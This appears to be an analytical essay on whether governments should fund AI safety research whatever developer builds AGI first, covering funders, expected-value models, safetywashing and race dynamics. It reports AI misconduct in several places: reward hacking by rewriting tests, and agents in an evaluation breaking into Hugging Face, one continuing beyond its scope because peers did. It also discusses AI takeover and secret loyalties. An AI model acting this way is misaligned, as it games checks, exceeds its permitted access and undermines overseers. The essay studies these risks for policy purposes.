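# Government Funding for AI Safety Research, Whoever Builds AGI First

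## AI safety research and who pays for it today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people can. Other definitions set different standards. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a 2023 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, distinguishes "weak" AGI, which can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, from "strong" AGI, which also has robotic abilities at least as good as most people's. The choice of definition can change the expected date by years. According to the essay, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus at the time expected weak AGI in 2026 and strong AGI about five years later.

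Few organisations could build such a system. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases on the industry, a handful of companies and research labs build the world's most powerful AI systems. They are usually called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government project that trained models of the same class would also be a frontier developer.

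Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, such as by improving their ability to write programs or recognise what is in an image. AI safety research is technical work to make these systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), robustness (keeping a model from failing on strange or hostile inputs) and evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour).

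Reward hacking is a typical safety problem. Developers train a system to score well on some measure of success, and the system finds a way to raise the score without doing the job. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to make a broken program pass its tests. Rewriting the tests is easier than repairing the program and earns the same score. Reward hacking is one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits that paper with turning philosophers' worries about AI into a technical agenda. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning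 and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

One safety method is training on human feedback, which researchers tried early on with summaries of texts. People read pairs of summaries and mark the one they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the first model to write summaries that the second one rates highly. This lets the first model learn preferences that nobody could write down as a rule. But it can also learn to write summaries that the second model rates highly and people don't prefer, which is another case of reward hacking. Because the technique makes a product more useful as well as better behaved, safety research and capability research overlap.

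### Competition and caution

People who expect AGI disagree about where its main danger lies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of thinking about it in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, and came back to them in 2023 in an essay on what governments should do. (He has since gone to work at Anthropic, a job he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.)

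In what he calls the "competition" frame, what matters most is who first builds AI that can automate scientific research. If one country does so first, its government will make many of the decisions about the technologies that follow, and the leading companies will have unusual influence over those decisions. People who think this way and feel sure which countries or companies deserve to lead will want to speed them up. They could invest more in AI in the less authoritarian countries, or support labs whose leaders seem likely to choose wisely.

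In the "caution" frame, the race itself endangers everyone. Haste could produce misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own goals at the expense of human ones. It could also lead rival powers to seize resources and permanently entrench their own values. The remedies are slower development and more trust between states. Karnofsky suggested creating an AI version of Pugwash, the international conference that works to reduce the risk of war, and discouraging governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research.

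Much of this advice conflicts. In the competition frame, the goal is to move as fast as possible, which is the central error in the caution frame. But a person's frame doesn't determine their position on every policy. A cautious person might want one country to be far enough ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead.

How much it matters who builds AGI first depends largely on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, whoever builds AGI will probably be able to use it as they wish, and the identity of the builder becomes the main question. If it is very hard, a rushed project could end badly whichever country runs it. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically damage the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers spread throughout. The survey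 is fairly good evidence that the specialists had not converged, though weak evidence about the risk itself.

Karnofsky gave serious weight to both frames but feared that the competition frame would dominate by default. His impression was that beating the bad guys stirs people more than avoiding a shared accident does, and that speeding up a favoured company is exciting and lucrative work. He included technical alignment research on his short list of things worth doing despite uncertainty about which frame to favour. But he wrote in the same Cold Takes essay that even $1 trillion, sent to the right place, would not let everyone relax about alignment.

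In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky mostly advised governments to hold back. He was nervous about most of the ways they might get involved, because nobody yet knew much about what the decisive situations would look like. He thought governments were "stickier" than companies and found it harder to drop rules and projects that had stopped making sense. He also worried that they leaned far too much towards competition. He first recommended avoiding premature action, including any build-up of capability research. Beyond that, he mostly emphasised hiring knowledgeable staff and gathering intelligence about AI in other countries.

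Yet he also listed grants for alignment research among a few steps with relatively little downside. He proposed paying for them through the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which finances much of American university science, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Together, the two spent over $10 billion a year and greatly influenced what researchers chose to work on. He added that the money should ideally go to the most crucial alignment problems. The agencies now have a joint programme, AI Forge. It pays for university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders.

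### Companies, philanthropy and governments

Money for safety research comes from companies, philanthropists and governments. The companies' spending is the hardest to track. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of three developers, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else (for Anthropic it cannot separate out staff), but it does not list safety separately. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked instead at the share of the companies' publications that concerns safety. A commenter on the piece objected that frontier labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many publish safety work that is commercially useful. If so, a count of papers will overstate the share of safety in what the companies do, and outsiders have no good way to correct for it.

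Philanthropy is easier to follow because large funders publish figures. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The thirteen funders in Manifund's summary table total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give through one another. Coefficient supplies more than half in both years, so its plans largely determine the philanthropic total.

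The UK has been among the more active governments. Its Alignment Project, a grant fund for alignment research, had over £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A separate British programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million from the state's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In October 2026 the government allotted another £120 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI), its body for testing advanced models, to fund testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

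The three sources of funding overlap. The Alignment Project is publicly run, but its backers include OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, as well as Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Some support comes as computing power instead of cash. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of computing, which it valued at $250 million, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

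All of these sums are small compared with the technology industry's capital spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion in 2025, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (2026). The table compares the safety figures with that total, with pounds converted at about $1.34.

| Money | Amount | How many times it fits into $410 billion | Source |
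|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, expected for 2026 | over $1 billion | about 400 | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | about 1,200 | Coefficient Giving |
| AISI, October 2026 allocation | £120 million ($161 million) | about 2,500 | EconoTimes |
| Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million ($79 million) | about 5,200 | Transformer |
| Alignment Project | over £27 million ($36 million) | about 11,000 | UK government |

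The comparison is rough. Capital spending buys data centres, chips and energy equipment, much of which serves ordinary cloud customers and some of which runs safety experiments. Much of the money for safety research goes to salaries, and little is needed for buildings. The British sums also cover whole programmes or allocations, while the $410 billion covers a single year. These differences do not account for a gap of three or four orders of magnitude, but a ratio of 11,000 to one does not show how much safety research would be enough.

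### Why the totals disagree

Nobody has a reliable figure for all spending on AI safety, partly because companies are secretive and partly because people count different things. For 2024, Coefficient Giving reports the $168 million given above. Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient, went through Coefficient's grants for the same year and found about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects. These figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because the larger one also covers security work and fieldbuilding, such as training courses for future researchers. For 2025, Manifund puts Coefficient's total at $409 million, compared with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, because Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two whole funds.

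There is a wider dispute over where safety ends and AI ethics begins. Ethics researchers study harms such as biased decisions by systems already in use, and they tend to see alignment as a problem of justice, while safety researchers see it as a problem of control. Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety (under 3% of the total), 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. On that count, a funder who classifies ethics as safety roughly doubles the measured size of the field without funding any more research.

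Older estimates have the same problem. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, a fivefold range that shows how uncertain the estimate was. Still, spending has grown too much since then for differences in definition to explain the increase. Coefficient forecasts that it alone will commit more than twenty times Ord's upper figure in 2026, though a good part of that money may go to things other than research.

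### The levers open to governments

A policy lever is a tool a government uses to change what other people do, such as a payment, a tax, a rule or a public body. Push funding pays for work in advance, as a research grant does, so the funder bears the loss if nothing comes of it. Pull funding, such as a prize, pays for results, which shifts that loss to the researchers.

For safety research, the push levers are open grant calls, directed programmes in which a manager picks the problems, and free or cheap computing time. Pull levers include prizes and purchase commitments, in which a government promises to buy something that does not exist yet if somebody makes it. Tax relief lowers the cost of companies' own research. Governments can also set up public institutes with their own staff and budgets. Other levers make developers pay, through an industry levy, a rule that a fixed share of research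 spending must go to safety, or compulsory insurance, which could cost more for riskier systems.

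## Why safety research can be worth funding whoever builds AGI first

A government that funds safety research today cannot know which developer will build AGI first. It may not need to. Suppose a method would make AGI less dangerous if an American company built it, and would do the same for a Chinese company. The method then has some value whichever company wins, and the government can add the two values together after weighting each by its probability. With any number of contenders, the sum is:

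value = Σ p(i) × a(i) × r(i) × L(i)

Here i is a developer that might build AGI first, p(i) is the chance that it does, and a(i) is the chance that it adopts the research if it is first. If it adopts the research, r(i) is the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so an r of 0.02 means two percentage points. L(i) is how much better the world would be if this developer's system turned out safe than if it turned out catastrophic.

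In an example with invented numbers, developers A, B and C have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being first, and chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 of adopting the research. The research cuts the risk by 0.02 for whoever adopts it, and L is 1 for all three. A then contributes 0.0090 to the sum, B 0.0036 and C 0.0016. The total is 0.0142, so the research lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points.

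Suppose C catches up, and 0.2 of the probability of winning moves from A to C. The value falls by about 14%, to 0.0122, entirely because C is less likely than A to adopt the research. If C's chance of adopting it rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the value would recover to 0.0138. However the probabilities of winning move, the value stays between 0.008 (C is certain to win) and 0.018 (A is certain to win).

Not everyone would set L at 1 for every developer. Someone who expects C to use a safe AGI to oppress people might give C an L of 0.2, and then the same shift causes a loss of about 25%. L is negative if a safe system under C would be worse than a catastrophe, and the research then does harm whenever C wins.

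| L for developer C | Value if C's chance is 0.2 | Value if C's chance is 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0142 | 0.0122 | −14% |
| 0.2 | 0.0129 | 0.0096 | −25% |
| −1 | 0.0110 | 0.0058 | −47% |

The total is positive even in the last row. With the original probabilities, the research would do more harm than good on average only if C's L fell below about −7.9. After C catches up, that threshold rises to −2.8.

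Money spent on one contender's lead can do harm if the government misjudges who should win. Suppose the government builds data centres for A and so moves 0.02 of the probability of winning from C to A. If the world is better by 0.5 when A wins than when C does, the expected gain is 0.01. If C would have been the better winner by the same margin, the expected loss is 0.01, and if they would have been equally good, the money bought nothing. With safety research, a mistake about p changes the size of the return but not its sign.

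However, a lead can allow time for caution. A commenter in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* points out that the United States could use its lead this way without other countries' cooperation. But this helps only if the leader actually slows down.

Estimates of p are poor, and events can quickly overturn them. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States had ten times China's computing power in 2025, giving it a lead of one or two years, and argues that Chinese leaders did not really believe in superintelligence. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that the Chinese state has an extraordinary record of redirecting capital once it sees a strategic opportunity. A research grant based on the essay's estimate would keep most of its value even if the reply proved right.

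Being first may also matter less than the formula implies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and that rivals could close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Several developers might then have AGI within a short time of each other. The formula counts only the first system, so it leaves out any way the research makes later systems safer.

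### What the argument needs

The argument holds only if research on current systems also applies to the first AGI, and whoever builds it knows about the research and uses it. The research also has to arrive in time, and it must not advance capabilities more than safety.

It is uncertain whether safety findings from current models will transfer to AGI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures, and the researchers compared them with 28 people who had each written a paper on the failure in question. The researchers measured success with public benchmarks and automated audits, but did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer building AGI would certainly do. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point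 out that tiny amounts of extra training can overwrite the behaviour that current alignment methods instil. In their paper on racing, they add that researchers often cannot tell whether findings about weaker systems will hold for stronger ones.

Some kinds of safety research should be useful to more developers than others. A fix that stops one company's chatbot from making racist remarks may be useless to a company with a different model. A theory of how goals form during training could apply to almost any system, but it is harder to predict whether it will be relevant at all. A funder who wants results that are useful whoever builds AGI first would favour general work and accept that more of it will fail.

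No method is likely to guarantee safety. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gathers proofs about how hard alignment is to verify. Checking whether a system meets a given alignment requirement on every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. For the most general designs it is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the answer. These are worst-case results, as Großmann accepts, and they leave room for methods that work on particular systems. They rule out a guarantee of safety, but the case for funding requires only that research reduce risk.

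They do suggest that r is modest, and there are other reasons to think so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe:

- misaligned AGI takes over;
- people misuse aligned AGI to dominate others;
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- a series of disruptions ends in the collapse of society;
- people hand over power to AI systems little by little, because competition leaves them no attractive alternative.

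Alignment by itself removes only the risk of takeover by misaligned AGI. Großmann argues that systems that are each aligned can still produce harmful results together. In the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but carried on after observing that its peers were doing it. Großmann still regards alignment as an important way to control risk, alongside political and institutional measures. This is an argument for a broader budget that includes safety research.

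The winner must be able to use safety research as well as know about it, and some outside results are of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most capable system it has built or deployed, and its "safety range" is the most capable system it could build or deploy safely. The danger comes when the frontier passes the safety range. Alignment research extends the safety range, while evaluation research helps the developer tell how close the frontier is to it. But a developer that learns it is about to pass its safety range gains little from the knowledge unless it can hold back, and in a close race it may feel unable to. Evaluation research may therefore have a low value of a for the developers that race hardest, even if they read every paper. A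 training method that makes a model safer without slowing the developer down depends much less on restraint.

A project's value also depends on whether it finishes before AGI arrives. If it has only an even chance of doing so, its value halves, from 0.0142 to 0.0071 in the illustration. Racing makes this problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if a race doubles the pace of development, each generation of models stays current for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it and use it in their work. People who favour racing reply that slower development would slow alignment research too, because researchers need highly capable models both to study and to use as researchers. Some work may have to wait for better models, but having longer with each one would still help.

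### A safe system in the wrong hands

An aligned system does what its controllers want, and they may want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present a dilemma in which misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while aligned AGI might let a few people take power from everyone else. Alignment could even make such a takeover feasible, because a would-be dictator cannot rely on an AGI with its own goals to carry out a plan with many steps.

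On a smaller scale, alignment methods already serve purposes that many of their inventors would dislike. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how censors use them. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse to answer. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is the same refusal training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Private owners can do similar things. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon shifted.

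A coup is the more extreme worry. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that senior officials in a government or an AI project could gain sole access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use these abilities to build up their power until they could take over.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that a takeover by a person would plausibly be worse than one by an AI. Its reasons are that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. A future AI might therefore behave better in power than a person chosen at random. Forethought also notes that future systems could be less nice than current ones, because they will have much more training for economically useful work and proportionately less for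 being helpful, honest and harmless. If a human takeover would be worse, L is negative for a winner who would use AGI to seize the world.

This objection is serious, but it requires more than the winner being bad. L is how much better a safe system is than a catastrophic one from the same developer, so it is negative only if life under the winner would be worse than the catastrophe. Someone can think a Chinese victory much worse than an American one and still prefer a safe Chinese AGI to a catastrophic one. L could be negative if the catastrophe is an AI government that treats people fairly well, but this is much harder to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction, unless the winner's rule would be so cruel that extinction was preferable.

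A funder can also choose research that is less useful to a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some work could make an AI takeover less likely without making misuse more likely. They suggest building systems with limited goals, which would have less reason to gather power endlessly, and aligning systems with everyone's interests instead of a small group's. They also recommend work on robustness and on AI control (ways to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). However, they see these mostly as possibilities. They examine methods in use, including training on human feedback and "constitutional AI" (in which a model gives the feedback, guided by written principles), and conclude that many of them plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train.

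Some safety research directly helps prevent a coup. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. Learning to find goals that a model picked up by accident would help auditors find goals that an official planted, so the same grant could reduce the danger from both.

It also matters who would pay for the work otherwise. A dictator wants obedient systems and will fund research on obedience without help from a democratic government, but has little reason to fund audits that outsiders could use to expose a secret loyalty. Public money therefore probably adds least to the research most useful to tyrants, which is another reason to spend it elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop either. They ask for competition among models, better auditing, public education, and researchers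 who think harder about how others will use their methods.

A gloomier view is that the winner's values don't matter. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the claim that once AGI exists, the outcome will be the same whichever group creates it, because nobody knows how to control it and everyone will die. The paper includes this in a list of dubious arguments, as a reason some people give for not worrying about malicious users. If the claim were true, funding one contender to get ahead would be pointless, and only research that improved the odds of controlling AGI would be worth funding. But if that research succeeded, the claim would no longer hold, and it would matter a great deal who controlled AGI.

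### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how safety work can advance capabilities. OpenAI used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT, so money spent on RLHF as a safety method would also have helped start the commercial boom in chatbots. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much RLHF improved safety and how much the boom shortened the time until AGI, and nobody has measured either well.

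Ren and colleagues studied the related problem of how to tell whether safety has improved at all. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety. To see how easily this could happen, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They reduced each model's results to a single capabilities score, using a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the models differ most. This direction accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

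For comparison, the ordinary tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, and a higher score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
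| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

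About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities, so a developer could raise its scores on them simply by training a bigger model. Small choices of method also mattered. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and there are two common ways to measure this. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. A funder who rewarded good Brier scores across different models would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

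These results show that stronger models score better, but not whether a given safety project made any model stronger. The correlation between models therefore cannot establish that half of safety research is really capability research, as is sometimes claimed. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability and several other fields that had no established benchmarks, and the models they tested are now old.

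The findings are more useful to public funders as a guide to which research to fund. If a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, companies will probably deliver it anyway, and a grant adds little. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, and resistance to jailbreaks did not improve, so both were better candidates for outside funding. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capabilities. Funders also have a reason to ask for this, because researchers can present capability work as safety work to win grants.

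More recent papers raise a different concern, more about how models are used than how they are trained. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold capabilities back, since nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research or sell it widely. If so, even a perfectly targeted safety result could speed up capabilities progress by removing that obstacle. The mechanism is plausible, but this is a conjecture that no measurements yet support. The effect would also reach much more of the field than the overlap that Ren and colleagues found, including work that teaches a model no new skill.

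Some safety work may reduce a model's capabilities rather than increase them. *Automated Researchers* tested for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the agents' methods may have damaged other skills unnoticed. Such damage would ease the worry that safety research accelerates capabilities, but it would also give developers a reason not to use the methods.

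Weak research might do the most harm if people trusted it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research and gather the evidence that each new generation is safe. The agents might produce huge numbers of studies with related errors that humans would struggle to spot. People could then conclude that a badly misaligned system was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

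False confidence matters because companies act on it. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Its estimate is 15%, but the true risk is 30%. Research then lowers the company's estimate to 8% and the true risk to 25%. The system is safer, but the company now releases it, exposing the world to a 25% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. A company willing to take more risk would have released the system anyway, and the research would then have only made the world safer. False confidence is most dangerous when alignment is very hard and the people in charge do not realise it.

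A funder can account for this in the formula by subtracting the risk added by acceleration. In the first illustration, the research cut the risk by 1.42 percentage points. Suppose it also brought AGI forward, and each lost month of preparation added half a point to the risk. The research would then reduce risk overall only if it brought AGI forward by less than about three months. Most single grants surely change the date by much less than that, but most also cut the risk by much less than 1.42 points, so the useful measure is the ratio of risk reduction to acceleration. By that measure, audits for hidden goals look better than general work on making models follow instructions.

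### Why racers and their critics can fund the same work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose later writing on the race for superintelligence became influential in Washington, argued in 2023 that anyone who wants to win should spend heavily on alignment. He feared that China would gain a decisive advantage if it built AGI first, but he thought the main obstacle to using AGI might be proving that it was safe. Few people would accept a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected warning signs, public alarm and political pressure to build up as AGI approached, as they had early in the covid pandemic. A company or country with a doubtful solution to alignment could then be unable to deploy the AGI it had built.

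He also explained that existing methods would not be enough because they rely on people to judge what a system does, and people will not be able to judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. His case is weakest on the public response, which he expected to be clumsy. If governments let companies deploy doubtful systems anyway, a racer has less to gain from solving alignment. Still, his case requires only a fair chance of a strong response. He thought alignment would be extremely valuable commercially even if safety turned out to be a major barrier in only half of the possible futures.

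Aschenbrenner's case rests on the same mechanism as the conjecture in *From AGI to ASI*: solving alignment lets people use more powerful systems sooner. He considers this a reason to fund the research, though someone worried about moving too fast would consider it a drawback.

Funding safety research should do little to slow a country's AI developers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, mostly through complexity, staff and delay. That would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold, while selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. The estimates are informal and cover fairly light rules about disclosure and testing. A cap on the size of training runs would set developers back far more. A research grant imposes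 no rules, so it should directly slow developers even less than the light rules would, apart from drawing researchers away from other work.

Critics of racing to build AGI also support funding safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the view that two rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the score for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a large enough lead to dominate.

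The order of the numbers matters more than their exact values. Even after these changes, a state never does worse by racing, whatever its rival does. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this claim by arguing that racing convinces rivals that they must race too, and that states can influence one another through deterrence and agreements. The cooperation they propose includes joint work by rival states on technical safety.

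People who doubt that AI is much of a race also have a reason to fund safety research. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Edison grew rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. If AI is similar, the winner's identity makes little difference to L, and a government has less reason to pay for anybody's lead. The stakes are also lower, so safety research is worth less than it would be with AGI on the way, but it does not lose its value if the wrong country comes first.

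So people in Karnofsky's competition and caution frames can support the same research budget. They are more likely to disagree about who gets to see the results. Aschenbrenner wondered whether alignment techniques would become trade secrets if they gave a competitive advantage, and a government determined to win would be tempted to classify them. In the illustration, keeping the research from B and C reduces its value from 0.0142 to 0.0090, a loss of 37%. If C has already caught up, secrecy removes more than half of the value.

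## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

If alignment is as commercially valuable as Aschenbrenner expected, developers have a reason to pay for it themselves, and public money may mostly replace theirs. But economics suggests they will still pay too little, because rivals can use much of the safety research a company pays for, and much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Competition makes both problems worse, because a developer could use the same staff time and computing power to get ahead.

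### Research that rivals can use

A published method for finding hidden goals in a model is close to what economists call a public good. Any number of developers can use it at once, and nobody can easily keep it from those who did not pay. The company that funded the research cannot charge other developers for this benefit, called a spillover, so it has little reason to count that benefit when deciding how much research to fund.

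In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that safety research combines large spillovers with high fixed costs, which a developer has to pay upfront however many customers it later serves. Suppose a safety method costs $60 million to develop and saves a company $1 in accident costs per customer. A single company with 100 million customers would save $100 million, so it would pay for the research. If four companies had 25 million customers each, each would save only $25 million, so none would pay. If one paid anyway and published the method, it would lose $35 million while its rivals gained a total of $75 million. If a government paid the $60 million and published the method, the four companies would together save the full $100 million.

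Developers do publish safety research, so the main concern is the research that nobody starts. Companies have extensively refined training on human feedback because it improves their products. Trout expects the shortage to be in exploratory work, such as controlling untrustworthy AI agents or designing systems with formal guarantees of safety. This work may need scientific breakthroughs that no single company can count on profiting from.

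The industry's reputation is also a kind of public good. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would hurt every developer, including the careful ones. Each developer can therefore benefit from the others' precautions while skimping on its own.

The argument is based more on theory than on measurement. Trout found few studies of how competition affects spending on safety in other industries. One found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it. Trout works for an AI insurance company and mainly argues for compulsory insurance, but considers public research grants essential.

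### Harm that falls on outsiders

A company has a financial reason to prevent harm only if it expects to bear some of the cost. Courts can make it compensate outsiders, but it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and, each year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. It would therefore turn down a precaution that removed the risk for $100 million a year, even though the expected benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

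Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in environmental accidents. But the risk of bankruptcy also gives owners a reason to take more care, because they would lose the company's future profits as well as its assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to a company's survival, it may take even more care than society needs. Many AI start-ups, however, probably worry more about falling behind and losing their investors, which gives them a reason to take less care.

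Some catastrophes would leave no courts to award damages. A developer that caused one would suffer too, but it would suffer just as much if a rival caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that hits everyone. In this model, the size of the catastrophe can have no effect on whether a developer delays. Well-designed liability that falls on the developer alone would still deter it.

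*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that, with more than a certain number of competitors, companies may race even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well enter and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

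### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race affects safety. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI is safe, and if the AI is not safe, there is a disaster.

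A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's win. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's capability exceeds its closest rival's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the rival. If the rival stays behind, it gets 1 − e with probability s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

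s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. The rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, which would be worth about 0.05 to it. Staying behind is worth the same, 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, overtaking would be worth almost 0.1 to the rival and staying behind only 0.06, so the leader would lose.

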